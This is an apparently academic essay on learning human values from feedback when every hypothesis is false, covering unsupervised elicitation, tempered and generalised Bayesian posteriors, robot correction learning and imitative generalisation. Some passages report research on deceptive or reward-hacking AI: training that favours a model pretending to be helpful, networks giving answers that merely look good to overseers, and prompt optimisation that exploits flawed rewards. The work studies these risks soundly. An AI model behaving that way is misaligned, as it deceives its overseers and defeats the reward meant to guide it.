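The offloading argument depends on base models containing a good deal of information about what people approve of. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for this information in four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that labels a set of claims true or false without human labels. ICM gives a set of labels a higher score when the base model can predict each label from all the others, and a lower score when labels contradict each other. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a new or changed label and usually keeps it only if the total score improves.

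On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smaller Llama model scored barely above chance and the larger one scored about 75%. The base models therefore contained much more information about moral judgements than their direct answers showed. ICM also beat the chat-assistant versions of the same models.

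Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by type of judgement. On commonsense morality, the smaller Llama model rose from 65% to 86%, and Mistral from 67% to 96%. On the benchmark's utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, both models reached only 60%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for different groups, using 8,094 statements that combine 38 rights with 213 identities. The base models erred on about 12% of the statements, the chat models on about 10%, and ICM on about 4%. They then trained a reward model on ICM's labels for 4,000 Norm Bank examples and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. A final reward model trained on the resulting labels judged 71% to 75% of unseen cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the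 final reward model won 72% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

"Correctly" here means "as the annotators did". Norm Bank is presented as a record of participants' views, not a standard to follow, and the ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The experiments are good evidence that a base model can predict such people's moral verdicts without being shown any of them for the task, but they don't test whether those verdicts are right.

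Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that such methods work because the supervision is already in the pretrained prior. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability under the model, so the most coherent set is also the one that takes the fewest bits to encode. This set need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In their example, people who put mayonnaise on burgers also put it on fries, so "mayonnaise for both" is the most probable pair, at 30%, although other sauces are more popular for each food separately.

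ICM's score is closely related to coherence. For learners with some labelled examples, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that rises as the prior needs fewer bits to encode all the right answers. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, a prior that needs 100 bits guarantees an accuracy of about 80%, while one that needs 1,000 bits guarantees 37%. The best prior for this purpose has the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the answers, and pretraining reduces this divergence. The result for learners with no labels rests partly on a conjecture.

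A coherent set of labels can also track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task at hand, though not ICM itself. One dataset contained public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On arithmetic problems, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions.

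Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic with contested political claims that a liberal or a conservative might make. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the politics, but every method they tested was about equally confident about both. They concede that the mixture is artificial. But a prior should leave open any question that people have not settled, and these methods did not, so the result still bears on unsettled values.

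### Learning one person's preferences

A good prior is of little use to a learner that can't update it. In theory, a language model could update its prior by reading its prompt. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of Bayesian accounts of machine learning, sets out the argument that if the pretraining text is a mixture of passages about different hidden "concepts", an ideal next-word predictor must infer from the prompt which concept is likely and weight its predictions accordingly. But the review reports that real models only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency. For example, their predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order.

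*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests updating directly. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user chose. Each user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a five-step scale from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. That makes 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. An exact Bayesian program that starts with equal weights on all 624 correctly predicts 58% of new choices after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

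Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, stayed at 37% accuracy, and models with only pretraining learned no better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues then trained three of the models to imitate one of two teachers. One was an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other was the Bayesian program, which made its best guess and was often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy for Gemma, trained only on flights.

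| Version of Gemma | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, after the final round | Web shopping, after the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on the oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training the model to imitate educated guesses worked better than training it to imitate correct answers. The skill carried over to shopping for real products, where the possible preferences are hard to list in full. The other two models showed the same pattern.

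The flight task is well specified for simulated users, because one of the 624 hypotheses is always true, but not for real people. When 500 participants stated their preferences and then chose flights, their choices did not always match those preferences, and every system did worse than with simulated users. The Bayesian program treats each reward function as either compatible or incompatible with a choice, so a single careless choice can rule out a person's real preferences. The language models trained on the program's guesses predicted people better than the program did.

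The original models also did well with real people from the start, although they still didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu, Sha and colleagues attribute the strong start to common tastes, such as a liking for cheaper flights, which the models could guess before seeing any choices. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the view that pretraining supplies a usable prior over preferences. The support is narrow, though, because a prior that fits typical tastes helps least with people who don't share them.

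A model may predict choices like a Bayesian but arrive at its predictions in some other way. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities that each trained Gemma model assigned to a user's possible preferences, which they call the model's beliefs. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity. The estimated beliefs were closer to the exact posterior in the Bayesian-trained model (KL divergence 0.35) than in the oracle-trained one (0.45).

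They then altered the beliefs and checked whether the recommendations changed exactly when the Bayesian program's would have. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time and the oracle-trained model 52%, close to chance, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that did not. The alteration had to cover eight layers and several consecutive tokens, as changing a single position had no effect.

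In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the recovered beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, and from 69% to 78% for the oracle-trained one. So the Bayesian-trained model makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves. They conclude that this model is only partly a Bayesian decision-maker. All their tests use simulated users whose preferences fit the assumed formula, apart from random choices added as noise, so the tests don't show what such a model would do if the formula were wrong.

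### What a prior over outputs leaves out

The hypotheses in the flight experiments are about what a person wants, whereas the prior in Korbak and colleagues' formula is over replies, and the reward function is given. The derivation works for any reward function, including a perverse one. Reversing the sign of every reward in the contract example, with λ = 1, gives a policy that offers vague reassurance 88% of the time. This policy is as valid a posterior as the original.

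The formula contains no hypotheses about values, so it doesn't depend on any of them being true. But for the same reason, it offers no assurance that the resulting policy serves anyone's values. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a hypothesis loses weight when it predicts the data poorly, whereas here the reward function keeps its full influence however badly it describes people. Developers have to test it earlier, when they train the reward model, and there they again face the problems of a misspecified hypothesis class.

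One could look for hypotheses inside the base model instead. To predict text well, the model must in effect distinguish between kinds of author, and training on feedback may shift probability towards some of them. Hubinger and colleagues think developers should want roughly this, a predictor of human text conditioned on something useful. But they object that a reward doesn't determine what the predictor is conditioned on. Rewarding helpfulness might select for text by a very helpful AI, by an AI pretending to be helpful, or by any other source whose output earns the same reward.

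When two sources produce rewarded replies equally often, training doesn't change their relative odds, but if a pretender earns approval more often than a sincere author, training favours the pretender. Suppose the base model gives 95% to a sincere author and 5% to a pretender, and that annotators give top marks to 60% of the sincere author's replies and 90% of the pretender's. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to ten top marks in a row raises the pretender's probability from 5% to 75%.

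To make the condition easier to interpret, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers ask people how probable it is that an output has some definite property and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Training would then approximate conditioning on that property. Failing that, developers could limit the reward, which would cap how far training can move the model from its prior. A cap would slow the pretender's gain in probability, but neither measure can distinguish two authors whose replies look the same to the people judging them. To tell which of them shares people's values, a learner would also need what Stuart Armstrong calls normative assumptions, which link what people do to what they want.

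## The view that a changed updating rule makes a false class usable

A learner whose hypotheses are all false can search for better ones, or it can keep them and change the rule for reweighting them as evidence comes in. Statisticians have developed several such rules, and robotics researchers have built one for learning what people want. If such a rule works, developers can use it to learn human values from feedback, even when the pretrained prior doesn't contain the truth about those values.

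### An update that needs no true hypothesis

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) start from a target that can exist even if every model is false. The analyst chooses a loss that measures how badly a hypothesis h fits an observation x. The target is the hypothesis with the lowest average loss over the process that generates the data. For example, if the loss is the distance between h and x, the target is the population median, and the analyst can learn about it without modelling the rest of the population.

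They then treat the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all the ways of spreading weight over the hypotheses, the learner picks the distribution q that minimises:

[the average, under q, of each hypothesis's total loss on the data] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The solution is:

q(h) = P(h) × exp(−total loss of h) ÷ Z

where Z makes the weights add up to one. If the loss is minus the log likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. The ordinary posterior is therefore the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, and nothing in the argument requires a true hypothesis. The KL term comes from a demand for coherence: updating on two observations together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL meets this demand.

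This also gives the prior a meaning when every hypothesis is false. A weight of 0.8 on a hypothesis can mean that the learner thinks it 80% likely to have the lowest average loss of any on the list. Bissiri and colleagues conclude that the analyst no longer needs to worry whether the problem is 𝓜-closed or 𝓜-open. That conclusion doesn't obviously extend to the strongly 𝓜-open setting, because an average loss requires a process to average over.

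Two changes to Bayes' rule follow naturally. A tempered posterior keeps the likelihood but raises it to a power w, the learning rate:

P(h) × P(data | h)^w ÷ Z

A generalised posterior uses some other loss:

P(h) × exp(−w × total loss of h) ÷ Z

At w = 0 the learner ignores the data and keeps its prior, and as w grows the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypothesis. Jewson explains that the generalised version needs w because a loss has no natural scale, whereas the requirement that probabilities add up to one fixes the scale of a likelihood. Doubling the loss leaves the target unchanged but doubles the influence of the data.

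### The resemblance to penalised training

The standard objective for training on rewards, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as Bayesian inference, has the same form. Maximising the expected reward minus λ × KL(policy ‖ base model) is the same as minimising:

[the average, under the policy, of −r ÷ λ] + KL(policy ‖ base model)

The loss is −r, the learning rate is 1/λ, and the base model serves as the prior. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times.

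The statistical update and the training objective are algebraically similar, but that doesn't make the trained policy a belief about values. In the statistical version, the weights range over hypotheses and the loss accumulates over observations, so a concentrated posterior reflects a lot of evidence. In training, the weights range over replies, the reward function is fixed in advance, and the policy concentrates because a developer chose a small λ. If a policy names every risky clause in a contract 99.98% of the time, that percentage is how often it gives the reply and doesn't measure anyone's confidence that the reply is right.

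Bissiri and colleagues allow updates on information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that a quantity is close to zero. A reward could enter the formula in the same way, even if it is a bad one.

### A slower approach to the same hypothesis

In the candid-replies example, people approve of candour 90% of the time about contracts and 30% of the time about poems, and the learner's hypotheses are fixed approval rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With feedback split evenly between contracts and poems, 100 verdicts typically gave odds of 4,700 to 1 for 0.5 over 0.8. With a learning rate of w = 0.1, they give odds of only 2.3 to 1, which looks much more reasonable for two false hypotheses. But 1,000 verdicts bring the odds back to 4,700 to 1, because a fixed learning rate slows the posterior's convergence without changing which hypothesis it converges on.

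Tempering doesn't protect the learner from an unlucky sample either. When the priors are equal, it shrinks the log odds but can't change their sign. The roughly 9% of learners who wrongly favour 0.8 after 100 verdicts would therefore still favour it at w = 0.1, though with less confidence.

When the priors are unequal, tempering prolongs their influence. A learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for 0.8 stops favoring 0.8 after about 82 verdicts at w = 1 and after about 820 at w = 0.1. With a pretrained prior, a low learning rate therefore helps if the prior is better than the feedback and hurts if it is worse.

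### How to choose the learning rate

*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that anyone using a general update must be prepared to post betting odds that match the posterior. After 100 verdicts, those odds would be 4,700 to 1 with w = 1 and 2.3 to 1 with w = 0.1. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose w but do not endorse any one of them. For example, an analyst who regards the prior as worth m observations can set w so that each real observation counts 1/m as much as the prior.

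They also suggest choosing w so that the posterior's intervals match confidence intervals, which contain the target at their stated rate. In the earlier example, where the data are normal with standard deviation 3 but every hypothesis assumes 1, setting w = 1/9 makes the 95% interval three times as wide and raises its coverage from about 49% to 95%. If the same learner were also estimating the mean of a second quantity, with standard deviation 1/3, the interval for that mean would need w = 9. Jewson notes that a single learning rate can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter, and describes methods that adjust the shape of the posterior instead.

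This kind of calibration would not help with the candid replies. Suppose the learner considers every rate from 0 to 1, and a coin toss decides which context each verdict comes from. The verdicts are then independent draws with a 60% chance of approval, so the ordinary interval for the overall rate already has the right width. The procedure would leave w at 1, and the learner would still become sure of a rate near 0.6, which is wrong in both contexts.

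Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the learning rate fall as data accumulate. Ordinary updating asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. Their coarsened posterior asks how probable it is that a hypothesis would generate data close to those observed, since the real data may be a slightly corrupted version of what the model describes. When KL divergence measures closeness, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with:

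w = 1 ÷ (1 + n/α)

Here n is the number of observations, and α is larger when the analyst expects less corruption. The data count as n × w observations, a number that never exceeds α.

In their simplest example, they test whether a success rate is exactly one half. The prior gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates. To tolerate errors that shift the average by about 0.02, they set α = 1,250. If 100,000 observations average 0.51, ordinary updating gives "exactly one half" a probability below one in a million, but the coarsened formula gives it about 96%. If the average is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability is below 1%.

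The table compares the typical odds favoring 0.5 over 0.8 in the candid-replies example under three rules. Setting α = 10 corresponds to tolerating an error of about 0.22 in the approval rate.

| Verdicts | Ordinary updating (w = 1) | Fixed w = 0.1 | Coarsening with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,700 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10³⁶ to 1 | 4,700 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10³⁶⁷ to 1 | 5 × 10³⁶ to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

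Coarsening is the only one of the three that keeps the learner unsure, but it also limits how far evidence can correct the prior. If the class included the true hypothesis, 0.9 for contracts and 0.3 for poems, with prior odds of a million to one against it, no number of verdicts would typically improve those odds by more than a factor of 9.5. Miller and Dunson acknowledge a milder version of this drawback, that the posterior stays vaguer than necessary if the model is better than expected. A developer who coarsens feedback when using a pretrained prior will keep depending on that prior, however much feedback they collect.

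### Where tempering does change the outcome

Grünwald and van Ommen recommend learning w from the data. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of learning rates. For each rate, it goes through the observations in order, updates on those already seen, and records how badly the hypotheses in the current posterior predict the next one. It picks the rate with the lowest total loss. It averages the losses of the individual hypotheses instead of taking the loss of their average forecast, so a posterior full of bad hypotheses can't score well just because their errors cancel out.

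That caused the failure in their regression problem. In a version with polynomial curves and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and performed very well. The method was competitive with ordinary updating when the model was correct, and clearly better than ordinary updating and cross-validation when the model was wrong. Learning w by Bayes' rule as one more unknown did not work, because the learned rate stayed too high.

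The candid replies help to explain why a lower rate can matter so much. Each approval multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by 1.6 and each disapproval by 0.4, so with 60% approval the average multiplier is:

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12

The odds for the worse hypothesis usually fall, since 0.5 is closer to the truth, but their average rises by 12% per verdict because a few learners get long runs of approvals and end up with enormous odds. If 0.5 were true, the average would stay the same. This effect matters little with two hypotheses, but in a class with very many false hypotheses, some are likely to have had a lucky run, and together they can hold most of the posterior.

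Tempering changes the multipliers to 1.6^w and 0.4^w, and their average is below 1 when w is below about 0.38. A learner that starts with even odds then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in favour of 0.8. If every hypothesis in the regression problem assumes the same amount of noise as the best one, a similar calculation gives a threshold of 0.5, because the noise at the difficult points has twice the variance that the best model assumes. The rate SafeBayes chose is just under that threshold.

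Besides slowing a learner down, tempering can lead it to the closest hypothesis when the class is large and ordinary updating fails to find it. It can't take the learner beyond that hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that whether people should adapt Bayesian updating to the task in this way needs discussion, and in 2014 they had no evidence of how often ordinary updating fails like this on real data.

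### A different loss, a different winner

Changing the loss changes which hypothesis the posterior converges to. Suppose the developer of the candid assistant thinks that hurting people is worse than being unhelpful, and multiplies the log loss by four whenever people disapprove. With feedback split evenly between poems and contracts, the average loss per verdict is then 1.32 for the 0.2 hypothesis, 1.52 for 0.5 and 2.71 for 0.8. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.2. Compared with 0.5, which wins under ordinary log loss, this hypothesis reduces the error for poems from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the error for contracts from 0.4 to 0.7. Reweighting the verdicts cannot make a single fixed rate equal both 0.3 for poems and 0.9 for contracts, which requires a larger hypothesis class.

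Most of the alternative losses that Jewson reviews have the more modest purpose of limiting the effect of any one observation, which makes learning less sensitive to careless raters. Log loss has no upper limit, so it heavily penalizes a hypothesis for giving a low probability to something that happens. Suppose one hypothesis predicts approval with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.9. A single accidental click on "disapprove" cancels the advantage that the first hypothesis gains over the second from 44 approvals. If the model is correct, many of the alternative losses still lead to the true parameter, though less efficiently. If the model is wrong, different losses lead to different parameters, and the analyst has to decide which one is worth knowing.

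When the target is human values, the choice of loss function is partly a moral one. A developer who picks log loss has decided, perhaps without noticing, that every verdict counts equally and that calibrated prediction is the goal.

### Scoring the average instead of its members

Another group of methods combines hypotheses instead of searching for a single best one. Yao and colleagues recommend one such method, stacking, over Bayesian averaging when no listed model is true. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) outlines the procedure, in which the analyst leaves out each observation in turn, has every model predict it from the rest, and finds the weights whose weighted average forecast scores best on the observations left out.

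For the candid replies, any weights that give a forecast of 0.6 are equally good. One solution puts two thirds of the weight on 0.5 and one third on 0.8, and another puts one third on 0.2 and two thirds on 0.8. Either lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673, whereas a learner that knew about the two contexts would reach 0.468. The weights are therefore a poor guide to what people want, even though the forecast is the best that this class allows. The same discussion repeats Yao and colleagues' caution that weighted averages of forecasts can't reproduce every true distribution.

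The justification for stacking also depends on the setting. Le and Clarke show that stacking becomes the best Bayesian choice in 𝓜-complete problems as data accumulate. They find no such result for 𝓜-open problems, where the limit of the forecasts isn't defined, though they note that others have used stacking there with good results.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, build the same idea into the posterior itself. They replace the average loss of the hypotheses with the loss of their average forecast in the optimisation problem that defines the Bayesian posterior, and keep the KL term. If the class is well specified, the new posterior concentrates on the truth much as the Bayesian one does. If some average of hypotheses predicts better than any single one, the new posterior converges to the best average and stays spread out however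 much data arrives. They prove that in this case the new posterior eventually predicts better than ordinary and generalised posteriors.

In one of their examples, a regression coefficient is +2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the rest. In terms of values, this is like half of a population liking something and the other half disliking it equally strongly. Under log loss, ordinary updating would settle on a coefficient near zero, as if nobody cared either way. The predictively oriented posterior can instead recover both groups.

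It could do something similar for the candid replies, but only if the feedback were grouped by context. Suppose verdicts arrived in batches of ten, each batch from a single unnamed context, and the class contained every rate from 0 to 1. Ordinary updating would still settle on 0.6. The new posterior would put about half its weight near 0.9 and half near 0.3, because that mixture reproduces the batches exactly. This wouldn't work with single verdicts, because an equal mixture of 0.9 and 0.3 gives the same prediction for each verdict as 0.6.

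These posteriors give up the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues required. McLatchie and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to compute the next posterior from the current one and a new observation. The posteriors are also hard to compute. Lai and Yao's 2024 variational method restricts the posterior to convenient shapes, and McLatchie and colleagues criticise the method for adding an error that more data can't remove. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates the posterior with m interacting copies of the parameters, which allows standard sampling methods. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m.

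Other recent work supports the diagnosis. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) compares standard and prediction-oriented inference as the model gets worse. The standard posterior collapses as data accumulate, even when the model is wrong, while the prediction-oriented posterior stays wide enough to give the observed data a high probability, although its estimates also become more biased. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) examines a method that derives uncertainty by simulating future data from a predictive model, and finds that the method's uncertainty estimates are unreliable under even mild misspecification. To correct this, the paper proposes bagging, which averages results over resampled versions of the data.

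SafeBayes and predictively oriented posteriors respond in opposite ways when a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than the individual hypotheses in it. SafeBayes favours posteriors whose individual hypotheses predict well, while the predictive methods accept hypotheses that predict badly alone if their mixture predicts well. A value learner that acts on its hypotheses has more reason to prefer SafeBayes. If it weights "likes it" and "dislikes it" equally and maximises average utility, it will behave as if people were indifferent, just like a learner that had settled on a utility of zero. Keeping both hypotheses is still useful, because it gives the learner a reason to ask whom it is dealing with.

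### A learner that can doubt all its hypotheses

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed a method for learning what people want. In their example, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's objectives can depend on its distance from the table but not on its distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm slightly closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup lower.

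Their solution starts from Boltzmann-rational choice, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Developers normally fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it along with the objective. If the push is an efficient way to achieve some objective in the class, the inferred β is high and the robot learns from the push. If the push is inefficient under every objective in the class, the inferred β is low for all of them. At β = 0, every objective gives every action the same probability, so the push leaves the robot's prior over objectives unchanged.

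Lowering β and tempering both flatten the likelihood, but they affect the normalising term differently. Suppose a hypothesis gives three options values of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, a person chooses the worst option with probability 9%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 30%, and the three probabilities are recalculated so that they still add up to one. Tempering with w = 0.1 instead raises each of the β = 1 probabilities to the power 0.1, giving 0.96, 0.87 and 0.79, which add up to 2.6.

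This difference allows a robot to learn β from behaviour. A low β makes bad choices more probable and good choices less probable, so the data can count for or against a low β. Lowering w, however, raises all three numbers, so a learner that picked w by maximum likelihood would choose zero whatever people did.

Exact inference over both quantities is too slow for a moving robot, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from effort. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push it felt:

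β = k ÷ [2 × (actual effort² − least effort²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. A straight downward push is close to the most efficient way of lowering the cup, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little gives a low one. From recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, the researchers estimated how probable each value of β is when the robot knows the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses this to judge how probable it is that it has understood a push, and scales its update accordingly.

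In their user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm on four household tasks, using both this method and one with a fixed β. On two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants were correcting. The researchers measured error as the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the path participants were told to teach. The new method's errors were significantly smaller when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when the robot had it (p = 0.9991).

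Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They did not feel that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.35) or understood them better (p = 0.46). One would expect this from a method that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't help it learn the right one. Only twelve people participated, and ten of them had technical backgrounds.

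*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) is an extended version that adds full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 objectives that combined efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it assigned almost equal probability to all 19 objectives and inferred a low β.

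When the starting position changed, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Its confidence fell again when all 12 demonstrations were combined, because other participants had taken paths that ignored the laptop. The method can therefore detect a missing feature only if people's behaviour sometimes distinguishes it from the features the robot has.

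Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low β can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose. With the candid replies, suppose the learner assumes that people value candour at either +1 or −1, and that they approve with probability exp(β × value) ÷ [1 + exp(β × value)]. It would infer a value of +1 with β = 2.2 from contracts alone, and a value of −1 with β = 0.85 from poems alone. From an even mixture, it infers a value of +1 with β = 0.4, and with enough verdicts it becomes sure of both. The low β correctly signals that something is wrong, but the learner interprets it to mean that people like candour and are careless about saying so.

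The limitation they consider most fundamental is that the more objectives a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to explain any single push, so β stays high even when that objective is wrong. The robot then needs plentiful and varied input to detect that no single hypothesis explains everything. This is a problem for using a pretrained language model as the source of hypotheses, since such a model can suggest a reason for almost anything a person does.

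A good prior could preserve some of the warning. Suppose a push has a 1% probability as noise around a familiar objective and a 50% probability under an elaborate objective that happens to fit it. With equal priors, the elaborate objective would be 50 times more likely after the push. If the prior makes it 100,000 times less likely than the familiar one, it is still 2,000 times less likely after the push, and the robot keeps treating the push as something it hasn't understood. But this works only if the prior distinguishes far-fetched motives from merely unusual ones. Otherwise the robot would also dismiss a sincere but rare preference.

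## The view that the prior itself has to be learned from people

Tempered and generalised posteriors change how a learner weighs evidence but not its prior. In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for changing the prior instead. He thought that a neural network trained in the usual way relies on a prior people would not endorse, and he proposed replacing that prior with people's judgements of which hypotheses are plausible. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, doubted that even those judgements could be final, and tried to describe a learner in which nothing is final.

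### The prior a neural network already has

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of Christiano's proposal, explains that "prior" here means a network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In Barnes's example of huskies photographed only on snow, "looks like a wolf" and "white pixels in the bottom half" are two such functions. Suppose the wolf rule gives a husky on grass a 95% chance of being a husky, and the snow rule gives it 5%. A learner that weights the rules equally will say 50%. People who find the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible will say about 95%, and more photographs of huskies on snow won't change either answer.

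Somebody can photograph a husky on grass and add it to the data, but Christiano was worried about questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to give the answer best supported by what it has learned, or the answer that will look best to the people training it. The two policies give the same answers wherever people can reliably spot a wrong one. The second policy may also be simpler, since it only has to account for what people can see, and networks tend to favour simple functions.

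Many questions about values are of this kind. We can check whether a user clicked "approve", but not whether she would still approve if she understood everything the system does. Canavan and colleagues tested the unsupervised methods described earlier, as well as methods that train a model on easy questions and rely on it to answer hard ones honestly too, and none performed reliably.

Christiano also made a more theoretical argument about universal priors, which give some weight to every computable rule. Such a prior gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a computable rival would give them, so with enough data it catches up. But if the fraction is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it can first fall behind by up to 693 nats of log loss. Meanwhile, the best-performing hypothesis may be a program that reasons about the world using a better prior. Such a program might predict well only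 because good predictions serve some other goal, and stop predicting well when nobody can check. Christiano proposed giving the outer system a prior so good that no program inside it could gain an advantage by using its own.

He was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice. Pretraining probably makes the husky case easier, because a model trained on text about huskies has information that favors the wolf rule. It helps less with questions nobody can check, because human text also contains a lot of information about which answers people find convincing.

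### Searching for a text

The proposal is known both as "learning the prior" and as imitative generalisation. Models imitate people's judgements of written hypotheses, and a search looks for the text z with the highest score:

log prior(z) + the sum over labelled examples of log P(label | example, z)

A text might describe each breed of dog or list the assumptions behind a forecast. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes has people judge new texts as the search reaches them, so that developers can retrain the models. People then read the text the search selects and use it to answer a random sample of the new questions. Another model learns to imitate their answers and then answers the rest.

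The models in this scheme imitate how people assess hypotheses, whereas a base model imitates what people write. People generalize from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, and the final model only has to answer more questions of the kind people have just answered. It can still fail on rare cases. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 questions, it has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 checks, and then a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer in the next 100,000.

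The example of candid replies shows how the scheme could help in learning values. One text might say that people like candid replies, and another that they like candour about work they have to rely on, but much less about poems they have just written. Feedback about contracts alone can't distinguish between the two. A prior that favours the first text by 20 to 1 predicts 87% approval for candour about poems. If people favour the second by 10 to 1, what they already know about each other is enough by itself to lower the prediction to 35%, close to the true rate of 30%.

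This works because the two texts fit the feedback equally well. When one fits better, its likelihood advantage grows with the data and can outweigh the plausibility judgement. Suppose the snow rule fits better by 0.01 nats per photograph, because trees sometimes hide the dog but never the snow. After 10,000 photographs, its advantage is 100 nats, while a judgement that the wolf rule is 1,000 times more plausible offsets only 6.9 nats. Barnes suggests having people compare texts in pairs, since asking them for log probabilities would be unreasonable. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the less plausible text only once in 10,000 comparisons when the gap is just 9.2 nats, so comparisons could hardly measure a gap of 100.

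A more detailed text could avoid the conflict by describing the dog and adding that snow is a useful clue in these particular photographs. If the search can find such a text, people only have to choose between texts that fit the data equally well. But if every text it can find is false, the texts will probably differ slightly in how well they fit, and with enough data these differences can outweigh any judgement of plausibility that people can express.

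### What fits in a readable text

People have to be able to read z, which limits what it can contain. Barnes notes that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and that writing instructions about protein folding might be harder still. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which lists imitative generalisation among the ways to make do with weak human supervision, points to a similar difficulty. A system may rely on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts it can learn from experience but which have no short description in words.

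A related experiment gives some idea of how much can be expressed in text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) gave language models deliberately flawed rewards in three settings and, in each, compared ordinary training, which changes a model's weights, with a search that only rewrites the model's instructions. When the search led a model to exploit a flaw often, the instructions usually described the exploit in plain English. But in two of the three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as training the weights did.

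Some instructions also had effects that a reader could miss. After the researchers had another model delete the exploits from them, a few harmless-looking phrases still encouraged those exploits. For example, telling a model that it was a "logic engine" working with a grading script made it more likely to copy the answer suggested by a fake script. The instructions also didn't need to mention a flaw if a model already exploited it without being told to.

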